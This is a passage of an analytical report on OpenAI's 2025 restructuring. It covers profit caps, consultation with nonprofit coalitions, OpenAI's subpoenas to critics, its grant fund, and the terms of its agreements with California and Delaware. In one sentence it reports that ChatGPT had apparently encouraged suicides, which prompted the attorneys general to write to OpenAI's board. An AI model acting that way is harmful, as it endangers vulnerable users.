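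| | Cap stays at 5 times | Cap rises 20 percent a year for ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap in 2035 | 5 times | About 31 times |
| Most that investors can receive | $100 billion | About $619 billion |
| Nonprofit's share, old structure | $400 billion | Nothing |
| Nonprofit's share, new structure | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Effect of the change on the nonprofit | Loses $300 billion | Gains $100 billion |

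A director would give away three quarters of the charity's money by accepting the new structure if the cap is fixed, but would forgo $100 billion by refusing it if the cap rises. No one can tell which is true without knowing the cap, even if they know the company's exact profits.

The comparison also depends on profit forecasts. If total profit were $80 billion, neither cap would apply. The nonprofit would get nothing under the old structure and $16 billion under the new one. This is why the August letter asked for estimates of above-cap profits as well as the caps.

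Musk later made a similar point in court. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether capped profits were compatible with a nonprofit, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). He added that with a very high cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit company. Musk had a financial interest in the argument, but a higher cap does let investors keep more of the profit.

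### Arnstein's ladder and two earlier advisory bodies

Planners have argued about this kind of consultation since the 1960s, when American cities had to involve residents in federal programmes to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the federal housing department on this, thought many cities were only pretending to involve them. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power residents had over the result.

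The two lowest rungs of Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, manipulation and therapy, are ways to manage people while seeming to involve them. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because residents may hear and speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In a partnership, residents and officials negotiate and share the decisions, and under citizen control residents run the programme.

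The March meeting was consultation in Arnstein's terms, because OpenAI asked for opinions and kept control of every decision. The emails used the word "partnership" but did not offer to share any decision about the restructuring, so in the same terms they were an invitation to more consultation.

The commission fits what Arnstein called placation, one rung higher, in which officials pick a few citizens as advisers and remain free to reject their advice. The commissioners were free to choose whom they met and what they wrote, and OpenAI published all of it, including their criticism of conventional philanthropy. But OpenAI chose the commissioners, set their topic and had no duty to follow their recommendations.

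The August letter fits Arnstein's ladder less neatly. Its signatories were asking for information, the third rung, when the commission had already reached the fifth. Arnstein recognised that informing people can be the most important first step, but a single ladder makes it look as if anyone on the fifth rung has already been informed. At OpenAI, outsiders could advise on a charity's future without knowing its share of the company. Participation and information would be better scored separately for a corporate restructuring.

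It is also fair to question whether Arnstein's ladder applies here. She was writing about residents whose homes the city might demolish, and they had an obvious claim to a vote. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and 60 organisations, nearly all from one state, have no obvious right to control the company on everyone's behalf. That is a good argument against giving them the top rungs, but not against telling them the terms.

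Advisory bodies at other AI developers had disappointed people before. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April, a little more than a week after announcing it. OpenAI's commission did much better, finishing its work and publishing a report. But both bodies depended entirely on the companies that created them, and the pressure that ended Google's council came mainly from staff.

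Access Now, a digital rights group, belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and civil society. It resigned in October 2020, writing that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. After resigning, Access Now no longer lent its name to the Partnership, but it gained no new influence over the companies.

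EyesOnOpenAI's members gave the commission their views and kept pressing Bonta to act, which was a better approach than staying quietly or leaving. Access Now had no state official to press, because none was deciding whether to block the Partnership's members from doing anything.

### How much the secrecy cost the coalitions

Outsiders can influence a company even when they lack information. The coalitions helped bring about OpenAI's agreement in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, although OpenAI had published very little by then. They did not need a valuation to object. The December 2024 announcement made clear that the nonprofit would stop running the business, and that was enough for them to ask two attorneys general to intervene.

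The commission is some further evidence against a simple link between information and influence. It endorsed nonprofit control, and the Associated Press made this the main point of its story. But OpenAI had accepted the same principle ten weeks earlier, so the report itself can't have caused the change. The commissioners might have argued for it privately in April. Even if they did not, the report had a modest influence, because it put OpenAI's own advisers on record as saying that nonprofit control and state oversight should continue, which would have made it awkward for OpenAI to back out during its negotiations with the states.

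Companies also have good reasons to keep some terms secret. OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft that summer. If it had published the smallest stake its nonprofit would accept, Microsoft could have pushed for exactly that. Investors had negotiated separate caps, and those with low caps would have complained if they learned that others had higher ones. Musk was also suing OpenAI, and anything it published could have helped his case.

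These reasons justify less secrecy than OpenAI maintained. The operating agreement described powers that the nonprofit already had, so publishing it would not have revealed OpenAI's bargaining position on the new terms. OpenAI could have given the range of the caps without naming investors. It could also have shown the sensitive papers to the commissioners under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish an opinion on whether the charity was getting a fair deal. OpenAI had chosen the five commissioners, who were respected people, and few outside audiences would have been safer. Washington State had given outside groups far more access in the Premera case two decades earlier.

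The best reply to this is that the public had regulators to look on its behalf. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May that they had discussed the matter "in detail" with Bonta's office, and they described productive cooperation with both states. In that situation, outsiders who don't know the answers can still help by telling officials which questions to ask, as Not For Private Gain had done with its 13 questions.

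This depends on how well the officials do their work. The coalitions could not check whether Bonta's staff had asked for the right documents or understood them, and they could not correct mistakes in a valuation they had not read. California's public file of charities' notices would not have helped them much either, because the negotiations were nearly over by the time a member of the public could have asked for it. OpenAI's notice reached the state only on October 10 and 13, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), and the two sides signed their agreement on October 27.

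Secrecy therefore hurt the coalitions most when they argued about the size of the nonprofit's stake. They could argue that the nonprofit should have control without seeing any contracts, but they could not show that a particular stake was too small. On September 11 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. This was more than three times the figure reported in January and at least a fifth of the company, which press reports valued at about $500 billion. It was unclear whether the settlement was generous or terrible. Even in November, with the final stake public, Not For Private Gain wrote that it could not fully assess the stake because OpenAI still had not disclosed the caps.

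## Subpoenas, funding questions and grants: how OpenAI answered its critics

OpenAI did not publicly answer the open letter of August 4, 2025, but its lawyers soon demanded documents from groups behind it. On August 19, a process server knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. Johnston was away, so he received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for his organisation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI opened a $50 million grant fund for nonprofits.

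### What a subpoena can cost a small group

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a third-party subpoena goes to someone outside the lawsuit. In US federal courts, including the one hearing Musk's case against OpenAI, a lawyer for either side can issue one without the judge's approval. The recipient can hand over the material, negotiate a narrower request, object in writing or ask the judge to cancel the subpoena. Objecting is usually cheapest, because the other side must then decide whether to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. But even objecting normally requires a lawyer, and ignoring a subpoena risks punishment for contempt.

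James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that answering OpenAI's requests would require extensive searches and large legal bills, and that fighting them in court would cost about as much. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found a lawyer who worked for free. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of that income.

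### Whom OpenAI subpoenaed, and what it wanted

By October 20, 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas. Five were the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, The Midas Project, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). The others were Ekō, which ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

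OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the company's list of nine requests to Encode, to show that they were reasonable. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reprints them in full. Five concerned dealings with Musk, and some of these also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute. Another concerned Musk's February 2025 bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

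The remaining three requests went much further. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates. It also asked for every document and message about OpenAI's governance or any change to it, and for everything "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53 was a California bill on safety disclosure that Encode was promoting and OpenAI wanted to change. Legislators were still debating it when a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin his subpoena at dinner. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its communications about two other bills, including AB 501.

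These requests threatened the groups' access to sources as well as their budgets. The Midas Project had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, its 50-page report on the company, and it also held private information about people who had signed the August letter. Critics depended heavily on former staff because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the restructuring, and few people would talk to a group that might have to give their messages to OpenAI's lawyers.

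### OpenAI's reasons and the groups' replies

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether its competitors were working with its critics. He pointed to Encode's brief in support of Musk and to other groups that had campaigned against the restructuring, some soon after they were founded. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and argued that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents, then negotiate a narrower list.

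OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk and Meta had opposed its restructuring, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of harassing the company, so evidence that he was secretly paying its critics could have helped its case.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, accepted that last point. But he thought such requests had to be narrow and factually based, and that these were neither. In objections quoted by thezvi, Page wrote that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in the case. All four had criticised Musk publicly.

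Page's argument is stronger. Asking about Musk's money was reasonable, but OpenAI could have done so without demanding a group's messages to legislators about SB 53. Kwon's point about negotiation is true of disputes between large companies, which have lawyers to negotiate for them, but a one-person charity has to find and pay for a lawyer first.

The groups mostly denied any connection to Musk and resisted OpenAI's other demands. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode wrote that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and that it had heard nothing more by October 10. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's funding with "man I wish", but he also did not produce everything OpenAI wanted. Judith Bell said the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI in person months earlier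 that it had no relationship with Musk. She called the subpoena to the foundation a "fishing expedition" to find out what it was planning.

No court seems to have ruled on any of these subpoenas. The closest thing to a ruling came in August, when a judge was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire it, after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" OpenAI was pursuing. (Discovery is the gathering of evidence before a trial.) This suggests the court thought OpenAI was overreaching, but it did not settle what any nonprofit had to provide. Kwon later said that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

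### How OpenAI's staff reacted

Calvin didn't describe his subpoena publicly until October 10, after the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

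Achiam compared the episode to the 2024 scandal over departing employees' non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that the company had admitted and corrected that mistake. Kwon, however, defended the subpoenas in two public statements and did not withdraw anything.

OpenAI's intent is harder to establish. Calvin accused it of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist, suggested that OpenAI might have hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. He had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody there knew about the subpoenas. Lee's explanation is plausible for August but less so for October, when a senior executive had read the requests and defended them.

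### Whether critics should disclose their own funding

OpenAI had been asking about its critics' money since the spring. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, wrote to CANI to request a meeting and a list of its funders. Politico quoted her as explaining that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" from Musk's campaign. Such similarity is weak evidence of a link, because people who oppose a charity's conversion will all sound somewhat alike.

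Some of OpenAI's other evidence was weaker. OpenAI noted that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the name came from their street, which used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Beyond naming Lawrence Lessig and Suchir Balaji's family, CANI does not seem to have published a list of its funders with amounts. SFist (2026) still called it an "anonymous group" in a March 2026 report on an AI ballot measure that Balaji's mother filed. The label is too strong for an organisation with a named president, but CANI could have avoided it by publishing its accounts.

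O'Leary's central question was whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. It deserves an answer because stopping the restructuring might have been worth billions of dollars to a rival, and an official who hears from a group claiming to speak for the public should know if a rival is paying for it. A group that asks a company to publish its contracts with investors also looks bad if it won't name its own backers.

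OpenAI had greater obligations than the coalitions because it held charitable assets and wanted two states to let it reorganise them, which gave the public a direct interest in the terms. The coalitions had no control over those assets and could only try to persuade, and their funding did not affect whether their legal arguments were correct.

Donors can also have good reasons to stay private, especially if they work in the industry. American charities file public tax returns but can usually leave out donors' names. In 2021, in a case against Bonta, the US Supreme Court struck down California's rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the attorney general.

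A sensible rule would require coalitions to publish the names of their large donors and any donor's significant stake in an AI developer, but not small donors' names, confidential sources or strategy. This would answer O'Leary's question for everyone, not only OpenAI's lawyers. CANI disclosed too little by this standard. EyesOnOpenAI does better because its leading members are well-known foundations, though it could still publish a budget.

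Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes a similar case about political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. It points out that Leading the Future, which opposes much AI regulation and whose backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, names all its donors, while a committee on the safety side has received money through a group that doesn't have to name them. Neither side is fully open, though, because Leading the Future also funds its own group that can keep its donors secret.

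OpenAI hasn't kept to the standard it set for its critics. Gizmodo recounted a 2026 San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which was recruiting nonprofits to support a child-safety measure. One nonprofit leader called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading" and was left with "a very grimy feeling". Child-safety groups had as much reason to want to know who was behind that campaign as OpenAI had to want to know who was behind CANI.

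### The People-First AI Fund

OpenAI committed $50 million to nonprofits in July 2025 and launched the People-First AI Fund on September 8, according to OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's nonprofit is now called, credits the idea for the fund to the commission that advised it on philanthropy. OpenAI signed its agreement with California seven weeks after the launch.

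| Awards announced | Total | Recipients | Average grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | About $195,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | About $1.6 million |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | About $307,000 |

The first awards went to community groups across the United States, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. The six larger grants went mostly to health organisations. One recipient, Dollar For, helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven and has cleared more than $150 million of debt, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The October awards focused on community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

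Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the first round, but it isn't clear whether any belonged to the coalitions. None of the six recipients of larger grants was a prominent member, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two longer lists with the coalitions' membership.

The worry about such grants is co-optation, in which critics soften because they depend on the organisation they criticise. Even if the company never asks for silence, the director of a food bank that has just received $195,000 may decide to leave corporate governance to others. Applicants have a similar incentive to stay quiet, and there were about 14 of them for every group that won money in December. Some were probably waiting for an answer while the two attorneys general were deciding what to do about OpenAI.

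The reply is that communities need the money, and the number of applicants is good evidence of that. The commission had heard from groups that had lost other donors. The terms are also generous, because recipients can spend the grants as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. A charity that turned down $195,000 on principle would have less to spend on its clients, and OpenAI might not notice the protest. The money legally belongs to charity already, and critics who want the nonprofit to behave like a real foundation have little reason to complain when it makes grants.

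Critics can complain about the size of the grants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the first awards a small fraction of the Foundation's roughly $130 billion in equity. The $100 million awarded by October 2026 is less than a tenth of one percent of that equity.

There is little evidence that the grants have weakened criticism, and no group is known to have dropped its objections after receiving one. But a charity that decides not to sign a letter leaves no public record, so the absence of known cases proves little. A researcher could learn more by checking whether recipients later signed fewer letters about OpenAI than similar applicants who were rejected. The Foundation has the list of applicants needed for this study.

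Community groups that want to criticise AI companies have another possible source of money. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026), an initiative whose funders include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, offered $10 million for community projects, including efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". OpenAI's fund gave away five times as much the next month.

### What happened to the groups

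The best-documented harm was to The Midas Project. After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An uninsured group has to think harder before publishing anything a rich company might sue over, so the harm may continue after the lawsuit ends.

Encode lost time, and Calvin said he went through the "most stressful period" of his career. Bell complained that reporters were writing about the subpoenas instead of "what's really at stake here", which for her was the future of the charitable assets.

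None of this stopped the coalitions. EyesOnOpenAI was still pressing Bonta in May 2026, when the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) put its membership at over 50 organisations. The coalition had claimed more than 60 in August 2025. A few may have left since then, but its counts have always been approximate, and no member is known to have resigned because of the subpoenas or to get a grant. Its largest members were also hard to intimidate, because a foundation with its own endowment and lawyers can bear the expense of a subpoena that might ruin a one-person charity.

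Alexander Oldham, who was outside the coalitions, backed down most clearly. He had worked in his family's boat-chartering business and filed two California ballot measures that would have created state watchdogs for AI companies. OpenAI looked into his background and asked the state's campaign-finance regulator to investigate. His stepsister worked at Anthropic, and his mother had invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. Oldham said that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, and Anthropic said it opposed the measures.

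Oldham withdrew both proposals in late February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", SFist reported. The pressure persuaded Oldham, a private citizen, that he had been "naive" to put an idea forward at all. The proposals were unlikely to become law anyway, because he had never planned a serious campaign, which would have needed hundreds of thousands of signatures and probably millions of dollars.

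## The agreements of October 2025 and what the coalitions gained

OpenAI reached agreements with California and Delaware while its subpoenas to critics were still in the news. On October 27, 2025, California's attorney general and OpenAI signed a six-page memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The two documents contain mostly the same terms, and Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in them. Each state agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's commitments, which is legally different from approving it.

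Each side could threaten the other. The attorneys general could sue, and in September they had written to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes their warning that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to release AI safely and that they would enforce this. OpenAI's executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, although Altman wrote after the deal that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The first term of California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, which does little for the mission but is easy for an elected attorney general to defend to voters.

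### Control of the PBC's board

The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but so can other shareholders. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as the nonprofit's alone, an easy mistake to make from the official summaries.

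For now the shareholders' power is weak. The nonprofit owned 26 percent of the shares at closing, so a removal it opposed would need the votes of about 90 percent of the other shares. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. The risk grows as OpenAI issues new shares. If the nonprofit's holding fell to 15 percent, a removal it opposed would need only 78 percent of the other shares.

The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission, sell the company or amend its governance guidelines. With some exceptions, it needs consent to create new shares that vote on directors. OpenAI had already offered the most important of these rights in its lawyers' letter of May 15.

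The main weakness is that the two boards were nearly identical. Eight people sat on both, and one, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat only on the nonprofit's. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". A majority of the nonprofit's directors could still remove any one colleague, including Altman, from the PBC's board. But this power would be a weak check if the whole group came to favor profit over the mission, because its members would have to remove themselves.

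The agreements try to deal with this in several ways:

- Within a year, a second director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer will help provide it, so a company employee will be teaching directors when to put the company second.
- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Obsolete thought that four of the eight might not. Altman is an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work.

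Todor Markov, one of the former employees who had tried to support Musk's case, thought the overlap was less serious than it looked because the nonprofit's directors still owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. To enforce it, however, a state would have to show that directors made a particular decision for the company's sake, and directors with two roles can usually give a reason that fits either role.

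### The power to stop a release

The most important new term requires that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the company's basic governing document.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that would earn $5 billion in its first year, and tests suggest that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Directors could weigh the $5 billion against the danger under the ordinary rule for PBCs, but the agreement requires them to ignore the money. If they were deciding how much to charge hospitals for the same model, they could take profit into account.

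California's agreement does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides. Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. Directors could also argue that a risky release serves the mission because it pays for safety research or keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI has long made similar arguments, so this seems a likely way for the duty to become ineffective.

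The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The public benefit corporation (PBC) must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. Kolter, the SSC's chair, can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

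The Safety and Security Committee has a great deal of power for its small size. According to LAist, OpenAI had named four members on its website. Kolter was the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board, so the other three also had duties to the public benefit corporation. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee but wanted to see who would be on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, thought the committee needed more independence.

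It also needs staff and information. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees for free, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This may be the most underrated term in the deal, because a determined committee could use it to have OpenAI's own researchers investigate a model. But the agreement sets no minimum staff or budget, and Not For Private Gain thought it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees without help.

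### Reports, meetings and notice

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This is a gain for outsiders because Delaware law doesn't require PBCs to report publicly. However, the agreement doesn't list any facts that the report must contain, and a company that has to demonstrate progress will probably say little about its failures.

Senior members of the PBC must be available for private meetings with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available for them twice a year.

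The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's control or mission, a significant reduction in its own Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of California. That is only a day more than California's existing notice rule for charities requires, but the terms are stronger because a notice doesn't count until it includes all material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Bonta would still have to go to court to stop any of these changes.

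A court in San Francisco will hear disputes over California's agreement, and neither party can end the agreement alone. The agreement applies only to the state and OpenAI, so the coalitions have no right to enforce the terms they had campaigned for. If they think OpenAI has broken a term, they have to write to the attorney general again.

The coalitions have one useful argument for revisiting the agreement, because Bonta expressly relied on the information OpenAI gave him and reserved his rights. EyesOnOpenAI later asked him to do so, arguing that OpenAI might have withheld important facts, according to the Economic Security Project.

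| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business through a management company | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove the PBC's directors; can veto some major changes |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance them | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance them elsewhere |
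| State oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Yes | No by default | Part of the PBC's published principles but not its certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent, by a 2023 report, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, with no claim above the caps | 26 percent, or $130 billion, plus a warrant and no claim above the caps |
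| Charitable work | Little | Health care, education and science | Health and AI resilience |

The comparison in Not For Private Gain, which this table draws on, suggests that state oversight could become more active even though it covers less. Before the deal, the attorneys general could supervise everything through the nonprofit but had no regular schedule for doing so. They now have meetings to attend and specific promises to check.

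The nonprofit's loss of AGI mostly benefits OpenAI's investors, above all Microsoft, which got about 27 percent of the PBC. Microsoft's new licence runs through 2032 and, unlike the old one, covers any AGI as well as OpenAI's other models, as Transformer reported. Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) gives the same dates. The panel only settles a question in a commercial contract, unlike the expert board that Weissman proposed in 2024.

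### Was 26 percent a good price?

The $30 billion stake reported for the nonprofit in January 2025 was 19 percent of OpenAI's latest valuation at the time, $157 billion, or 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion.

Much of this $100 billion increase came from OpenAI's rising value. At a $500 billion valuation, a 9 percent stake would have been worth about $44 billion and a 19 percent stake about $96 billion, so the larger share added between $34 billion and $86 billion. Obsolete was too harsh in attributing the high figure only to the valuation, although the $30 billion figure came from a press report and may have been an early bargaining position.

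The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with a larger payout the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise in 15 years means growth of almost 17 percent a year.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can only guess at its value. Suppose, for illustration, that it lets the nonprofit buy a tenth of the company at a price that values the whole company at $5 trillion, ten times its value at closing. If the company is worth $5 trillion when the warrant expires, the warrant is worth nothing, because the nonprofit would pay the full market price. If the company is worth $6 trillion, the warrant is worth $100 billion, and at $10 trillion it is worth $500 billion.

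Obsolete cites a report by The Information that the warrant could bring the nonprofit hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, under which the payment should be near zero at about that valuation and grow only above it. Perhaps the nonprofit can buy the shares far below the price that triggers the warrant, or The Information's source was speaking loosely.

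Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed over caution. But the payment depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a reckless release in 2027 that damaged the company would reduce the payment. The incentive to gamble may be a bigger problem, because a warrant's holder gains from a huge success but does no worse in a disaster than in a modest success. The nonprofit's ordinary shares partly offset this incentive, since they lose value in a disaster.

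In exchange for the shares and the warrant, the nonprofit gave up its old stake and its claim to profits above the caps. If OpenAI never grows large enough for the caps to matter, this was an excellent trade. The old stake of about 2 percent would have been worth $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation, a thirteenth of what the nonprofit received.

The new terms are good for the nonprofit in ordinary outcomes but bad if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined, which is the outcome the nonprofit was founded to prepare for. Using estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, Obsolete valued an OpenAI that builds AGI at $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that under the old caps. An 80 percent share would have been worth about $25 trillion, compared with $8 trillion for a 26 percent stake that later share issues didn't dilute. No charity could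 easily spend even $8 trillion, but the caps were also supposed to stop a small group of investors from owning most of the gains from AGI.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put a fair stake for the nonprofit at more than 50 percent. He valued control of the company at 20 to 40 percent, not counting profits above the caps. His total is probably too high for the deal OpenAI made, because the nonprofit kept part of its control and shouldn't also receive full payment for it.

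### The $25 billion commitment

On the day of the restructuring, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, announced a $25 billion commitment. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, said the money would go to health and "AI resilience" (practical ways to reduce the risks of AI while keeping its benefits). He did not set a deadline for the spending or say how much each area would get.

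Not For Private Gain welcomed the new focus on AI safety but saw a conflict of interest, because good safety research might find expensive faults in OpenAI's models and a programme for displaced workers might teach them to use ChatGPT. The Foundation's later plans at least include independent testing of AI models, as its advisory commission had requested.

The Foundation has been slow to spend. In March 2026, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including its first spending towards the $25 billion. That was about 0.5 percent of the Foundation's stake, which by September was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent a year, or about $10 billion. A new organisation needs time to hire people, and the Foundation would have to sell shares to raise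 such sums. But its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it can sell ordinary shares without losing that power.

### What stayed secret

California published its agreement, and Obsolete obtained and published the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so outsiders could read more about OpenAI's governance than before. But the agreement defines the SSC's authority mainly by referring to a written decision of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The public has only one quoted phrase from that decision, about overseeing safety processes for the development and release of models. The phrase doesn't settle whether the SSC can stop a training run or a risky use of a model inside the company.

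OpenAI also did not publish the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or the one that entitles the nonprofit to the PBC's staff and research. The agreement guaranteed a copy of the SSC contract only to the attorney general.

No independent valuation became public either. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names Moelis & Company, an investment bank, as the state's financial adviser, but gives none of its figures or conclusions. OpenAI's nonprofit board had its own financial advisers, whom OpenAI describes as independent but does not name. California's agreement includes a statement that the deal was fair to the nonprofit, but this is one of the statements Bonta relied on, not a finding by his office.

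The secrecy around price is harder to justify after the deal than during the negotiations, when OpenAI had to hide its minimum terms from Microsoft. OpenAI's large investors presumably know how much the warrant could dilute their shares, so the secrecy mainly keeps this information from the public, on whose behalf the nonprofit holds the warrant. EyesOnOpenAI could see the price the nonprofit received but, unlike the advocates in the HealthNet case, had no published valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

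### What each coalition got

| Demand | Made by | Result | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate the restructuring | EyesOnOpenAI | Met | Both states investigated for more than a year |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Not For Private Gain | Partly met | It appoints the PBC's directors but no longer runs the business |
| Put the mission first in the PBC's certificate | Not For Private Gain | Partly met | Only on safety and security |
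| Let the nonprofit fire directors and executives | Not For Private Gain | Partly met | The agreement mentions only directors |
| Make most directors independent | Not For Private Gain | Partly met | The PBC's board judges its own members |
| Keep the profit caps | Not For Private Gain | Refused | OpenAI abolished them |
| Reserve AGI for the nonprofit | Not For Private Gain | Refused | The PBC can sell it |
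| Value the assets independently | EyesOnOpenAI | Partly met | Delaware hired an adviser but published no valuation |
| Separate the charity's board from the company's | EyesOnOpenAI | Partly met | Two directors must serve only the nonprofit within a year |
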